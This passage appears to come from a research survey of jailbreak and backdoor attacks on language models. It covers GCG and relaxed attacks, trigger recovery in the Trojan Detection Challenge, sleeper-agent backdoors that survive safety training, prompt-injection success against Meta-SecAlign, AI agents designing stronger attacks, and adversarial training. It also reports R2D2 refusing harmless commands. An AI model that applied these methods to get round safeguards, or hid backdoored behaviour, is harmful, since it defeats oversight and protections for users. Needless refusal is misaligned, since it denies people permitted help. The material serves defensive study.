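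The known input has to be in the set that the attack searches. Otherwise, the attack could fail even if it searches that set well. Some tests accept any input that produces the right output, while others require the particular input that the tester hid. Attacks have done far better when any working input counts.

### Outputs found by brute force

Carlini and colleagues built their 2023 test cases from the outputs of GPT-2, an early and small language model. They took short pieces of text from Wikipedia and put different token sequences in front of each one, then recorded what the model wrote next. They tried every possible sequence, or a million random ones if there were too many. For example, GPT-2 almost always writes "Obama" after "Barack", but after "The first name [Barack" it is likely to close the bracket instead. They made the rarest output they recorded the target, so they knew that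 at least one sequence produced it, and the attack had to find a sequence that did.

The tests used targets with a rarity of about one in a million and let the attack control 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens. Two leading attacks of the time solved few of the cases. ARCA, which uses gradients to choose token swaps much as GCG does, solved 11.1%, and GBDA, an early relaxed attack, solved 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, ARCA still solved only 30.6% and GBDA only 9.5%.

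The same two attacks had succeeded at most 8% and 1% of the time against Vicuna, a chatbot fine-tuned to avoid toxic replies. Those low rates don't show that Vicuna is robust, because the attacks also miss most of the solutions known to exist in GPT-2.

Carlini and colleagues asked that nobody rely on a future attack until it at least passes these tests. GCG came out soon afterwards, but nobody appears to have published results on the same cases for GCG or any later attack. Random search would be a useful baseline. A standard GCG run makes 256,000 tries. If one sequence in a million works, that many random tries would solve about 23% of the cases, and GCG would have to solve more than that to show that its gradients help.

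Tests built by brute force can include only cases that brute force can solve, so they will contain nothing as hard as finding the one suffix in $10^{20}$ that gets a chatbot to explain how to open the neighbour's lock. The target outputs in these tests were also short and mostly harmless. Carlini and colleagues used GPT-2 because brute force on larger models would have taken too much compute, and they expected attacks that fail on GPT-2 to do no better on models with safety training.

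### Known solutions that GCG missed

Other experiments have given GCG problems with a known answer. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) looks for strings that affect a model the same way as an ordinary prompt. It measures the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two prompts give every reply the same probability. The original prompt has a divergence of zero from itself, so a perfect solution exists whenever the search allows prompts of that length. For some prompts, GCG didn't get close to zero, even with a better starting point than usual. The paper suggests trying algorithms that insert or delete several tokens at once, which might also help with pairs of tokens that work only together.

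*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) defined bad behaviour simply as any reply containing the word "purple". After adversarial training, GCG could still find suffixes that produced the word, but it often needed far more than the usual 20 suffix tokens and 500 steps. One successful run used 300 tokens and 2,300 steps. Another used 200 tokens, 3,000 steps and a handwritten instruction as the starting point.

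Longer suffixes also enlarge the perturbation set, so not all of this difference is a search gap. But the result shows that adversarial training can make bad inputs harder to find without removing them. A trainer who sees GCG's success rate fall after training may therefore overestimate the improvement if they haven't changed GCG's settings.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

A backdoor, also called a trojan, makes a model produce a chosen output, the payload, when the prompt contains its trigger. The person who plants the trigger knows what it is, so researchers can also use trojans to test attacks against a known answer.

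The organizers of the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge planted 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 payloads, in each of two Pythia language models with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. In one case, the trigger was an innocent sentence about investing and the payload was a damaging terminal command. Competitors received the model's weights from before and after the planting, all 100 payloads, and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80.

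The competition used two scores. The forcing score measured how closely the model's output matched the payload when it received a submitted string. The recovery score measured how closely the submitted strings matched the planted triggers. Both relied on BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share, which is 1 for identical texts. For a payload with planted triggers $Y$ and submitted strings $X$, the recovery score was

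$$\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}\;\max_{x\in X}\;\text{BLEU}(x,y)$$

A team that found two of the ten triggers exactly, and whose other guesses had no words in common with the remaining eight, would score 0.2. Guessing also earns some points. Random sentences that resemble the known triggers score about 0.14, because they share some short phrases with the real ones. Maloyan and colleagues report these results for the smaller model:

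| Method | Forcing score | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| GBDA | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, public code | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |
| Random sentences | – | about 0.14 |

Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), who won that track, describe their experience in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*. Their strings made the model produce every payload on their own computers, and they attribute their slightly lower official score to rounding errors. But the strings resembled the planted triggers barely more than random sentences did. No team identified the planted triggers or scored above 0.17 for recovering them.

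Maloyan's PhD thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), reports the same scores, 0.987 and 0.167. These come from the original competition, so they don't independently confirm the result. Maloyan suspects that the difference between forcing and recovery grows with model size, but has tested only the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

### How tuning raised the forcing score

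GCG scored 0.068 with its public code and 0.987 when the winning team used it. The organizers had used a form of adversarial training to make the triggers hard to find with standard methods such as PEZ and GCG. Anyone who tested this defence only with the public code would have concluded that it worked well.

One of the winners' main changes was to the loss, which GCG normally averages over all the tokens in the target. If the model always writes its most likely token, a single wrong token can change the rest of the reply. Suppose that with one suffix, nine tokens of a ten-token target have a probability of 99% and the tenth has 20%. With another suffix, all ten have 80%. The average loss is 0.17 for the first suffix and 0.22 for the second, so GCG selects the first. Yet the model will probably get the tenth token wrong with the first suffix, while it is certain to write the whole target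 with the second, because no other token can have a probability above 20%.

Straznickas and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the least likely token. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on token $i$ of an $n$-token target, they minimized

$$\frac{1}{\omega}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\omega \ell_i}\right)$$

This is close to the average when $\omega$ is small and close to the largest single loss when $\omega$ is large. The change narrowed the objective gap, which removed part of what had looked like a weakness of the search. Adjusting GCG's other settings cut the average time to force an output from 120 seconds to 17 on one data-centre GPU.

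The winners also found that starting the search from a known trigger helped them find others, even when the payloads were unrelated. Sometimes GCG needed only one to three steps. They couldn't explain why, but the result suggests that a trainer who already knows one failure may find more by starting the search from it.

### Why the planted triggers stayed hidden

Most of the planted triggers weren't local optima, so GCG could start at a planted trigger and still find a nearby string with a lower loss. It failed to find a better string for only about a third of the triggers in the final version of the smaller model, and for 5.5% in an earlier practice version. Fifty steps of GCG from a planted trigger lowered the loss by about 30% in the final model and 70% in the practice one.

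GCG was searching for strings with a low target-string loss, and it found strings with a lower loss than the planted triggers had, so the low recovery score is not a search gap in the strict sense. That loss does not distinguish planted triggers from other strings that happen to work. Straznickas et al. and Maloyan et al. both tried other objectives that might favour the planted triggers, without success.

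Accidental triggers probably also far outnumber planted ones. Pythia's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly $10^{94}$ strings of 20 tokens. Even if only one in $10^{60}$ forced a given payload, that would make $10^{34}$ accidental triggers, compared with ten planted ones. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly found that backdoors that unlock harmful replies could still be set off when the experimenters replaced the original trigger with other words they chose.

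### Finding triggers by the traces they leave

Later methods have recovered planted triggers more often, in some cases without searching for a string that forces a known output. Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, make use of the fact that a model may memorize the examples that planted its backdoor. They first compare the model with a clean one to find about 600 suspicious tokens, then have the model continue writing from each. If it writes a long run of tokens with probabilities above 90%, the text may be a memorized trigger and its payload. They then make small changes to these candidates and check whether the output stays the same.

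Bhasin and colleagues' method recovered every trigger in their training set of poisoned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, and it correctly classified 12 other models as clean or poisoned. But these models gave their trojan sequences probabilities very close to 1, which made them unusually easy to spot. Bhasin and colleagues warn that a version of their method might do badly on triggers that work only when complete, like those in the Trojan Detection Challenge.

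They also tested whether their checks could tell planted triggers from substitutes, using five models from another competition, in which a secret keyword made a chatbot comply with harmful requests. Adding an innocuous instruction to the end changed the effect of the planted keywords less than the effect of the strings contestants had found. The method ranked a planted keyword as more likely to be the original than a contestant's string in about 90% of comparisons. Bhasin and colleagues suggest trying a loss that rewards this kind of stability, which might help an attack recover planted triggers.

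Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner also looks for memorized examples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the scanner extracts candidate phrases and ranks them by their effect on the model's outputs and attention. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reports that it detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. But it may miss triggers that vary with the context, or models trained not to react to inexact versions of the trigger.

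Khilar's method looks for a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model. It measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the early layers' response to each token, then compares this with the same measurement on clean fine-tuned models. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two models of around 360 million parameters, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked out "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. But when Khilar trained backdoored models with a penalty that suppressed this signal, the method found none of the triggers, and the backdoors still worked every time.

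Short triggers are easier to find by search. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows 150,000 one-token triggers, which a tester could try one by one, but more than $10^{15}$ three-token triggers. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) compared two search methods on four models with up to 12 billion parameters. Both methods always found a one-token trigger. On a three-token trigger, a method called Class Subspace Orthogonalization scored between 24 and 30 out of 30, while the other method scored between 7 and 19. On a two-token trigger, the other method scored zero every time. *CSO-LLM* (2026) tested a wider range of methods and also found that several did well on some one-token triggers but much worse on a three-token one.

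Partly recovering a trigger may not be enough to reproduce the hidden behaviour. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025), the trigger word ranked between second and fifth among the candidates in five poisoned models, so a tester who checked only the top candidate would have missed it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose trigger was the word "deployment" in a particular format. The method ranked prompts about deployment highest, but none of them set off the hidden behaviour.

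Natural failures could be easier or harder to find than planted triggers. Nobody trained a chatbot on repeated examples of the locksmith story, so methods that look for memorized text or unusual weight changes would have nothing to detect. But the story would probably work in many wordings, while an exact-match trigger works in only one. Tests with planted triggers therefore show that attacks can miss a particular working input, but they don't measure how often attacks miss natural failures.

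### Training when the attack misses the trigger

Adversarial training may fail to remove a behaviour even when the attack finds inputs that trigger it. Suppose a model has a backdoor that makes it explain how to pick locks when the prompt contains a secret phrase or some similar phrases. If the attack finds only the similar phrases, training on them can teach the model to refuse in two ways. The model can lose the backdoor entirely, or it can restrict the trigger to the exact secret phrase. Both give the same low training loss, but the second leaves the backdoor in place and makes it harder to find.

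In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models, including one that made a model behave harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour could survive standard safety training and even adversarial training. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognize their triggers better, so they looked safe in evaluations while keeping the harmful behaviour.

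Sheshadri and colleagues tested more directly what happens when a trainer has only substitute triggers. They used the five 7-billion-parameter chatbots with secret keywords that Bhasin and colleagues later studied. They trained the chatbots with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer the better of two replies. In some runs they also added triggers that a competition team had reconstructed, and in some they added LAT. The trainer knew roughly what harmful replies looked like but never had the real trigger. The table gives four of the models' scores when the prompt contained the real trigger. Higher scores mean safer replies.

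| Model | Before training | DPO | DPO with substitute triggers | DPO with LAT | DPO with LAT and substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.9 | −8.7 | −4.2 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| B | −7.0 | −1.3 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| C | −4.6 | −4.3 | −4.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| D | −10.1 | −4.3 | −4.4 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

Substitute triggers helped noticeably on models A and B but made little difference on C and D. On the fifth model, DPO scored −12.7 with or without them and appears to have strengthened the backdoor slightly. LAT improved the scores much more, even in a version that used no substitutes. It reduced performance on a general-knowledge test by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone.

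The triggers may still have had some effect after LAT. The four models trained with DPO and LAT scored between 3.9 and 4.3 without a trigger in the prompt, well above their scores with one. The difference was largest for model C, which scored 3.9 without the trigger and 0.0 with it.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*, but they didn't test it on the models from that study. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes more cautiously that specialized training can reduce the risk under defined conditions.

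Earlier results with untargeted LAT were less encouraging. Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot, each triggered by a keyword and producing a nonsensical string. They then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 good replies from one of two datasets, using either embedding-space or latent-space attacks. LAT removed the backdoors more effectively than embedding-space training with one dataset but less effectively with the other, even though the backdoors were the same. With some settings, both kinds of training made the backdoors stronger.

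The difference may be partly due to what each attack aimed for. Casper and colleagues used an untargeted attack, which was not designed to push the model towards a nonsensical payload. Sheshadri and colleagues used a targeted attack that aimed for harmful replies, the same behaviour that the triggers released. LAT may therefore be able to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger, but it is probably more reliable when the trainer can guess what the hidden behaviour looks like.

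## Attack algorithms compared at equal computing budget

Researchers can show that an attack misses inputs by running a second attack on the same problem, without planting any inputs. Suppose two attacks may each use any 20-token suffix and the same amount of computing. If the older attack ends with a loss of 4 and the newer one with 0.5, the older attack stopped at least 3.5 above the minimum. If only the newer attack gets the model to explain the neighbour's lock, a working suffix existed and the older attack missed it. But the comparison doesn't show how far the newer attack is from the worst case, and the next attack may beat it by just as much.

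### Measuring the budget

Studies of image classifiers compare attacks by limiting how much each may change the image. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) points out that language models have no natural equivalent, because attackers can usually write almost anything. Papers therefore limit queries, computation or running time, and the choice can change how attacks rank. Running time also depends heavily on the hardware. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) recommends counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are individual arithmetic steps, because gradient steps, calls to an attacker model and calls to a judge can all be measured this way.

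A common estimate is 2 FLOPs per parameter per token for a forward pass and 4 for a backward pass. A 7-billion-parameter model processing 25 tokens then needs about $3.5\times10^{11}$ FLOPs per forward pass. A budget of $10^{17}$ FLOPs allows roughly 285,000 forward passes, slightly more than the 256,000 tries in a standard GCG run.

Attacks run for the same number of steps can use very different amounts of compute. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) measured attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. One GCG step took $3.3\times10^{14}$ FLOPs, and one round of PAIR, in which an attacker model rewrites the prompt, took $9.7\times10^{13}$. At those rates, 500 steps of GCG take about 85 times as much compute as 20 rounds of PAIR.

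### Attacks written by AI agents

*Claudini* (2026) implemented 33 published attacks and then had AI agents write new ones. The main agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, could read the code and results of all 33. It repeatedly designed, programmed and ran an algorithm, then used the result to plan the next one. The agent's algorithms, rather than the agent itself, searched for the attack strings.

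Each algorithm had a budget of $10^{17}$ FLOPs to choose the 15 tokens of a model's input so that the model would output 10 random tokens. Random targets test only the search, because tricks specific to jailbreaks, such as concentrating on the first word of the reply, don't help with them. The researchers also removed such tricks from the published attacks. They scored the algorithms by target-string loss, apparently averaged over the 10 tokens, and held out some random targets for the final test.

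To make the comparison fair, the researchers tuned the settings of 25 of the published attacks with Optuna, an automatic tuning program, running 100 trials for each on Qwen 2.5 7B. The agent ran about 100 experiments in total, starting on Qwen. When progress stalled, the researchers moved it to Llama 2 7B and then Gemma 7B.

By its sixth experiment, the agent had beaten the best of the 2,500 tuning trials. Its version 82 reached a loss of 0.12 on the Qwen development targets, less than a tenth of the tuned attacks' 1.41. On new targets, it reached 0.27, compared with 2.24 for the best tuned attack and 7.62 for untuned GCG, which had used the same computing budget but ended far above the minimum loss. If the losses are averages per token, the model typically gave each target token a probability of 76% with version 82, 11% with the best tuned attack and 0.05% with GCG.

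The table gives losses on new targets for some of the attacks. I-GCG is a variant of GCG that changes how gradients pass through the model. ADC is a relaxed attack that starts with weights spread over the whole vocabulary and gradually narrows them to a few tokens.

| Attack | Kind | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Token-space | 7.62 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 4.15 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
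| GCG, tuned | Token-space | 5.32 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| I-GCG, tuned | Token-space | 2.24 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 3.16 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| PGD on the simplex | Relaxed | 7.12 | 6.04 | 1.88 | 3.54 | 3.64 | 4.44 |
| ADC | Relaxed | 8.62 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 6.63 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| ADC, tuned | Relaxed | 5.24 | 7.02 | 1.27 | 10.89 | 5.74 | 6.03 |
| Genetic algorithm | Search-based | 10.76 | 14.76 | 9.97 | 8.66 | 8.43 | 10.51 |
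| Agent's version 82 | Relaxed | 0.27 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 4.49 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

The tenfold improvement is specific to Qwen. Averaged over the five models, version 82's loss was about a quarter lower than that of the best tuned attack. On Llama 2, it did worse than even untuned GCG, although the agent had spent 44 of its experiments on that model. On Gemma 2 2B, untuned ADC easily beat version 82.

This task also gives some indication of how far the new attacks are from the minimum loss, because it has a solution in plain language. A 15-token input has room for the 10 target tokens and a short instruction to repeat them. Only one agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found this strategy. Within eight attempts, it wrote an algorithm that put the target into the starting input and reached a loss of 0.04 on new Qwen targets. The researchers excluded this algorithm from the main comparison because they wanted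 better search methods. But its result shows that the lowest possible loss was at most about 0.04 on average, so most of GCG's loss of 7.62 was search gap.

The published attacks did much worse than a simple instruction, even with a budget of about 285,000 forward passes. This may be because the instruction and the copied target tokens help little without each other, so a search that changes one token at a time misses the combination. Attacks on chatbots may miss plainly worded jailbreaks for the same reason.

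Most of the agents' progress came from combining published ideas and adjusting their settings. Version 82 combines ADC with a gradient adjustment from I-GCG, and the agent tried 46 variations of its settings. Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot, independently arrived at essentially the same algorithm. When Claude started with only GCG and internet access, its best loss on the development targets was 2.12 instead of 0.12. Both main ingredients of version 82 had been public since 2024, about two years before they were combined into a much stronger attack on Qwen.

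### Transfer to an adversarially trained model

An attack that is good at making a model produce random tokens might be useless in practice. The researchers therefore tried the new algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model adversarially trained to resist prompt injection. They gave it 50 ordinary user instructions, each accompanied by text containing a hidden instruction to print a particular word. The attack could add 20 tokens to the hidden instruction and had a budget of $10^{18}$ FLOPs.

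The best tuned attack from the literature succeeded in 82% of the 50 cases, and the best algorithms from Claude and Kimi succeeded in 100%. All of them searched the same set of suffixes with the same computing budget, so a working suffix existed in the 9 cases the published attack missed. The new algorithms were developed on other models and on tasks other than prompt injection. On the 8-billion-parameter version of the model, with a tenth of the budget, Kimi's algorithm reached 92% and Claude's 84%.

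These success rates don't carry over to jailbreaks, because getting a model to print one harmless word is easier than getting it to write a page of lock-picking instructions. The attacks also worked on token IDs, and *Claudini* acknowledges that some suffixes may turn into different tokens when typed as text. Every attack in the comparison could therefore have a lower success rate with real text.

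### Which kind of attack leads

Among the untuned attacks on random targets, variants of GCG had the lowest average losses, with the best at 3.23. Relaxed attacks ranged from 4.44, level with GCG, to more than 16. Attacks without gradients all averaged above 10. Yet the agents' best algorithms were relaxed attacks that rounded to real tokens at every step. An attack that uses continuous values can evidently still search well for text, but its success depends heavily on how it narrows the choice of tokens.

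Random targets are a poor test of search-based attacks, whose main strength is writing prompts that make sense. On harmful requests they do much better. Li and colleagues compared GCG with PAIR on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set. They report average harmfulness scores from two automated judges as success rates:

| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 4B | Average |
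|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 58.2% | 47.7% | 80.6% | 64.5% | 77.9% | 65.8% |
| PAIR | 42.9% | 65.3% | 96.8% | 85.0% | 47.0% | 67.4% |

PAIR and GCG have almost the same average, but PAIR leads by 20 percentage points on Llama 3.1 and trails by 31 on Qwen3.5. Their perturbation sets differ, since PAIR may rewrite the request and GCG may only add to it. A trainer who chose either attack by its average would test some models much more weakly than the other attack could.

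Rankings within the GCG family also depend on the target model. Li and colleagues gave several variants 32,000 tries each. One variant, which starts from a suffix already known to work, scored far above GCG on Llama 2 (89.6%) but far below GCG on Qwen3.5 (58.2%).

Relaxed attacks can perform very differently depending on the test. PGD on the simplex matched GCG on random targets, but in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* it succeeded on 13% of harmful requests to Llama 3 8B, compared with 70% for GCG. The two attacks didn't have equal computing budgets in that experiment, so the difference may come partly from the settings.

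### Faster gradients

A faster attack can find more successful inputs in a fixed time, even with the same search strategy. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* tested GCG with gradients that a small linear model predicts from the hidden states. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the success rate on Qwen 2.5 3B was 50.9% with predicted gradients and 49.4% with exact ones. On Llama 2 7B, it was 19.4% with predicted gradients and 17.2% with exact ones. These differences are within the margin of error, but using predicted gradients roughly doubled the number of successful attacks per second.

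Unlike GCG, embedding-space attacks don't test candidates exactly, so errors can build up from step to step. Ten-step PGD on Qwen 2.5 3B succeeded 72.1% of the time with exact gradients and 18.7% with predicted ones. For a single-step attack on Qwen3 4B, using predicted gradients produced about six times as many successes per second but lowered the success rate from 12.6% to 6.8%. In adversarial training, such an attack would supply examples faster but miss more of the worst ones.

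The predictor also takes time to train. In one embedding-space experiment, it saved time overall only after 1,280 to 2,113 attacks. It may need retraining when the model changes, which is awkward for adversarial training because the weights change after every batch.

### Where the adversarial tokens go

GCG normally adds its tokens after the request, but the algorithm doesn't require this. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) tested it on 100 harmful requests with the tokens in each position. Prefixes did better only on Qwen 2.5 7B, at 60% against 45%. Suffixes did better on the other four models, with 94% against 71% on Mistral 7B and leads of 1 to 8 percentage points on the other three.

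They also moved finished attack strings to the other end of the request, without any further search, and counted a success if either placement worked. This raised the success rate for prefixes on Vicuna 7B from 83% to 99%. The effect was larger when they reused strings on a different model. Suffixes found on Llama 2 worked on 24% of requests to Vicuna in their original position, and on 73% when either position counted. Some of these gains might come from having two attempts, which could be checked by testing the original placement twice. But one extra test per string takes very little compute compared with a GCG run, and a set that contains only suffixes leaves out inputs with the string at the start.

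Li and colleagues gave their improved version of GCG eight times as many tries on Llama 2, but its success rate rose only from 66.0% to 67.2%. When they allowed 40 tokens instead of 20, and in some cases put them before the request, the rate reached 71.4% with the smaller number of tries. The same change raised the rate on Qwen3 4B from 54.2% to 77.6%. A plateau in an attack's success rate may therefore reflect the limits of the perturbation set or the algorithm, even when many working prompts exist.

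### Many samples instead of one long search

GCG uses its computing budget to improve one suffix, but an attacker can instead write many different prompts and test each once. In *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, a diffusion model wrote 2,000 prompts for each of the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, and the attack on a request counted as successful if any of its prompts worked. The paper compared this with two other ways of using 2,000 attempts. Best-of-N randomly scrambles the request's words, capitalization and characters. The paraphrasing baseline uses an ordinary language model without safety restrictions to reword the request.

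The table shows results for Llama 3 8B and three versions trained to be more robust, one with LAT, one with circuit breakers (which disrupt the hidden states that lead to harmful replies) and one with MIXAT (which combines relaxed and token-based attacks). The paraphrasing test covered only those three versions.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | With LAT | With circuit breakers | With MIXAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
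| GCG | 70% | 20% | 8% | 1% |
| PGD on the simplex | 13% | 0% | 3% | 1% |
| AutoDAN | 59% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| PAIR | 25% | 14% | 7% | 1% |
| Best-of-N | 100% | 6% | 77% | 2% |
| Paraphrasing | – | 59% | 41% | 20% |
| Diffusion sampling | 100% | 98% | 100% | 88% |

Plain paraphrasing beat GCG every time on the robust models, even though it used no gradients or feedback. Sampling many reworded requests therefore explains a good part of the diffusion attack's success. The rest seems to come from choosing prompts that fit the harmful reply, since the diffusion attack and paraphrasing made the same number of attempts. Much of GCG's shortfall comes from the inputs it was allowed to try, because it had to keep the original request while the other two attacks could reword it.

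The attack's success depends heavily on the quality of the diffusion model. With Dream, a model trained on about 3% as much text, the attack succeeded on only 3% of requests to the LAT model and 5% to the MIXAT model. Testing with Dream alone would have made both models look robust to this kind of attack.

The published comparison puts the diffusion attack orders of magnitude ahead in success for a given amount of compute, but it omits the compute needed to run the prompts on the target. Compute measurements for Llama 3.1 8B allow a rough correction. Testing 2,000 prompts with one 256-token reply each would take about $1.3\times10^{16}$ FLOPs. Generating the prompts would take about $2\times10^{16}$, because the diffusion model uses only about a billion of its parameters for each token. Excluding the judge, the total is about a fifth of the compute used by a full GCG run. With 100 prompts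 per request, the attack also succeeded on 53% of requests to OpenAI's GPT-5, compared with 13% for Best-of-N and 4% for GCG suffixes made for Llama 3.

In one version, the diffusion model used feedback from the target by writing several candidates at each step and keeping the one that made the target most likely to give the harmful reply. With the same computing budget, this did no better than drawing more prompts without feedback.

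### Sources of error in comparisons

Differences in tuning can be as large as the differences between algorithms. On random targets, tuned GCG averaged a loss of 3.26, about the same as the best untuned variant. If a paper compares its own tuned attack with GCG's default settings, any advantage it finds may therefore come from the tuning. Tuning on one model can also make an attack worse on others. Using Optuna to tune ADC on Qwen lowered its loss there from 8.62 to 5.24 but raised its loss on Llama 2 from 6.63 to 10.89.

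Some published rankings reverse when other researchers test the same attacks. Chacko and colleagues report that their relaxed attack succeeded on 31.5% of requests to Llama 2 7B, against 10% for GCG. On the same model, *Claudini* reports a loss of 13.53 for the relaxed attack and 4.15 for GCG, where lower is better. Li and colleagues found that their improved GCG beat the original on all five models they tested, but *Claudini* reports a loss of 12.38 for it on Llama 2, about three times the original's. The random targets in *Claudini*, its settings or the way its researchers rebuilt each attack could explain these reversals.

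Even for plain GCG, reported success rates can differ widely. On JailbreakBench requests to Qwen3 4B, Li and colleagues report a success rate of 47.7%, while *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* reports 0%. The second experiment probably ran each attack for much less time, since it completed one about every ten seconds, while a GCG run by Li and colleagues on Llama 2 took seven minutes. Li and colleagues also tested the ten best suffixes for each request and kept the highest score. A report that GCG failed is hard to interpret unless the paper also states how long the attack ran and how many of its suffixes the researchers tried.

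An attack's measured success depends on the number of replies sampled per prompt as well as the number of prompts tried. If a prompt produces a harmful reply 2% of the time, a single reply will usually be harmless, but 50 replies have a 64% chance of including at least one that is harmful. On Llama 3.1 8B, sampling those 50 replies takes less compute than one GCG step. *AdversariaLLM* therefore records the compute used to find a prompt separately from the compute used to sample replies to it. Otherwise, researchers may credit an algorithm with successes that came from sampling more replies.

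*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* tested a baseline without any search, adding one random suffix to each request. On Llama 2, this got harmful replies to 8.1% of the HarmBench requests, nearly half of GCG's 17.2%. Search made a clear difference on Qwen 2.5 3B, where the random suffixes reached only 5.9%, compared with GCG's 49.4%.

Judge errors also affect measured success rates, especially for attacks with thousands of attempts. In the diffusion attack paper, switching to a different automated judge lowered the attack's success rate from 88% to 45% on the MIXAT model and from 98% to 82% on the LAT model. The diffusion attack still beat Best-of-N on every robust model, so its lead over Best-of-N is more certain than its exact success rate.

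A lower loss doesn't always mean a more successful attack. On Gemma 3 4B, Li and colleagues found that AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts, and a faster variant of GCG both had a success rate of 71.8%, though their losses were 5.74 and 0.66. AutoDAN's prompts evidently led to harmful replies that began differently from the target. The losses in *Claudini* measure how well each algorithm searches, but if the loss a trainer uses doesn't capture most harmful replies, a tenfold better search may add few new failures to the training data.

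## Experiments that train models on relaxed and on token-level attacks

A stronger attack is useful for adversarial training only if training on it makes the model harder to break. Researchers have tested this by training copies of the same chatbot against different attacks, then attacking each copy with real prompts. In these experiments, the texts an attack started from mattered at least as much as how thoroughly it searched around them.

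### Training on GCG suffixes

R2D2 was the first adversarial training method that made a chatbot noticeably more resistant to several kinds of attack. Mazeika and colleagues released it in 2024, along with the HarmBench requests. They applied it to the 7-billion-parameter Mistral base model, so the natural comparison is Zephyr, an ordinary chatbot built on the same base. Each of the 2,000 training steps used 224 ordinary examples and 32 harmful ones with GCG suffixes. To save computation, R2D2 updated its suffixes only every few training steps.

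R2D2 resists GCG, the attack it trained on. *MIXAT* reports that GCG succeeded on 85% of 40 HarmBench requests to Zephyr and on none to R2D2, though another table in the paper gives one success. But persuasive rewriting, in which a language model rewords the request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, still succeeded on 65% of the requests to R2D2. For example, the burglar's question might become a plea from somebody whose elderly neighbour has fallen behind a locked door. R2D2 had learned to refuse requests followed by odd strings, and the plea doesn't contain one.

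R2D2 also learned to refuse requests because of their phrasing. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but told one when they asked "Could you please tell me a story?" Asking politely also got it to answer a harmful request that it otherwise refused. They also wrote 40 harmless commands in the HarmBench style, such as to explain how to bake a cake or change a tyre. Zephyr answered all of them, while R2D2 answered 42.5%.

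Standard tests of usefulness did not reveal this problem. R2D2 scored slightly higher than Zephyr on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. But such tests usually leave out the chat template, the markers that chat software puts around a user's message. With the template, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions, while Zephyr refused none.

### Replacing the suffix search with PGD

Xhonneux and colleagues asked whether a model trained only on perturbed embeddings would resist real text. They tested CAT and a variant, CAPO, which adapts a method for training on preferences between replies. Let $r_s$ be the probability of the safe reply under attack divided by the original model's probability for it without an attack, and let $r_h$ be the same ratio for the harmful reply. CAPO minimizes

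$$\left(\ln r_s - \ln r_h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With $\beta=0.25$, the loss is lowest when $r_s$ is $e^2$ (about 7.4) times $r_h$. The loss rises if the ratio grows further, so training doesn't push the model to refuse ever more strongly. CAPO can therefore keep the model from refusing everything without including ordinary requests in its training data.

The table shows attack success rates on 40 HarmBench requests for three of the models. The last column gives the share of the 40 harmless commands that each model answered.

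| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless commands answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | None | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 100% |
| | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 100% |
| | CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | None | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% |
| | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% |
| | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
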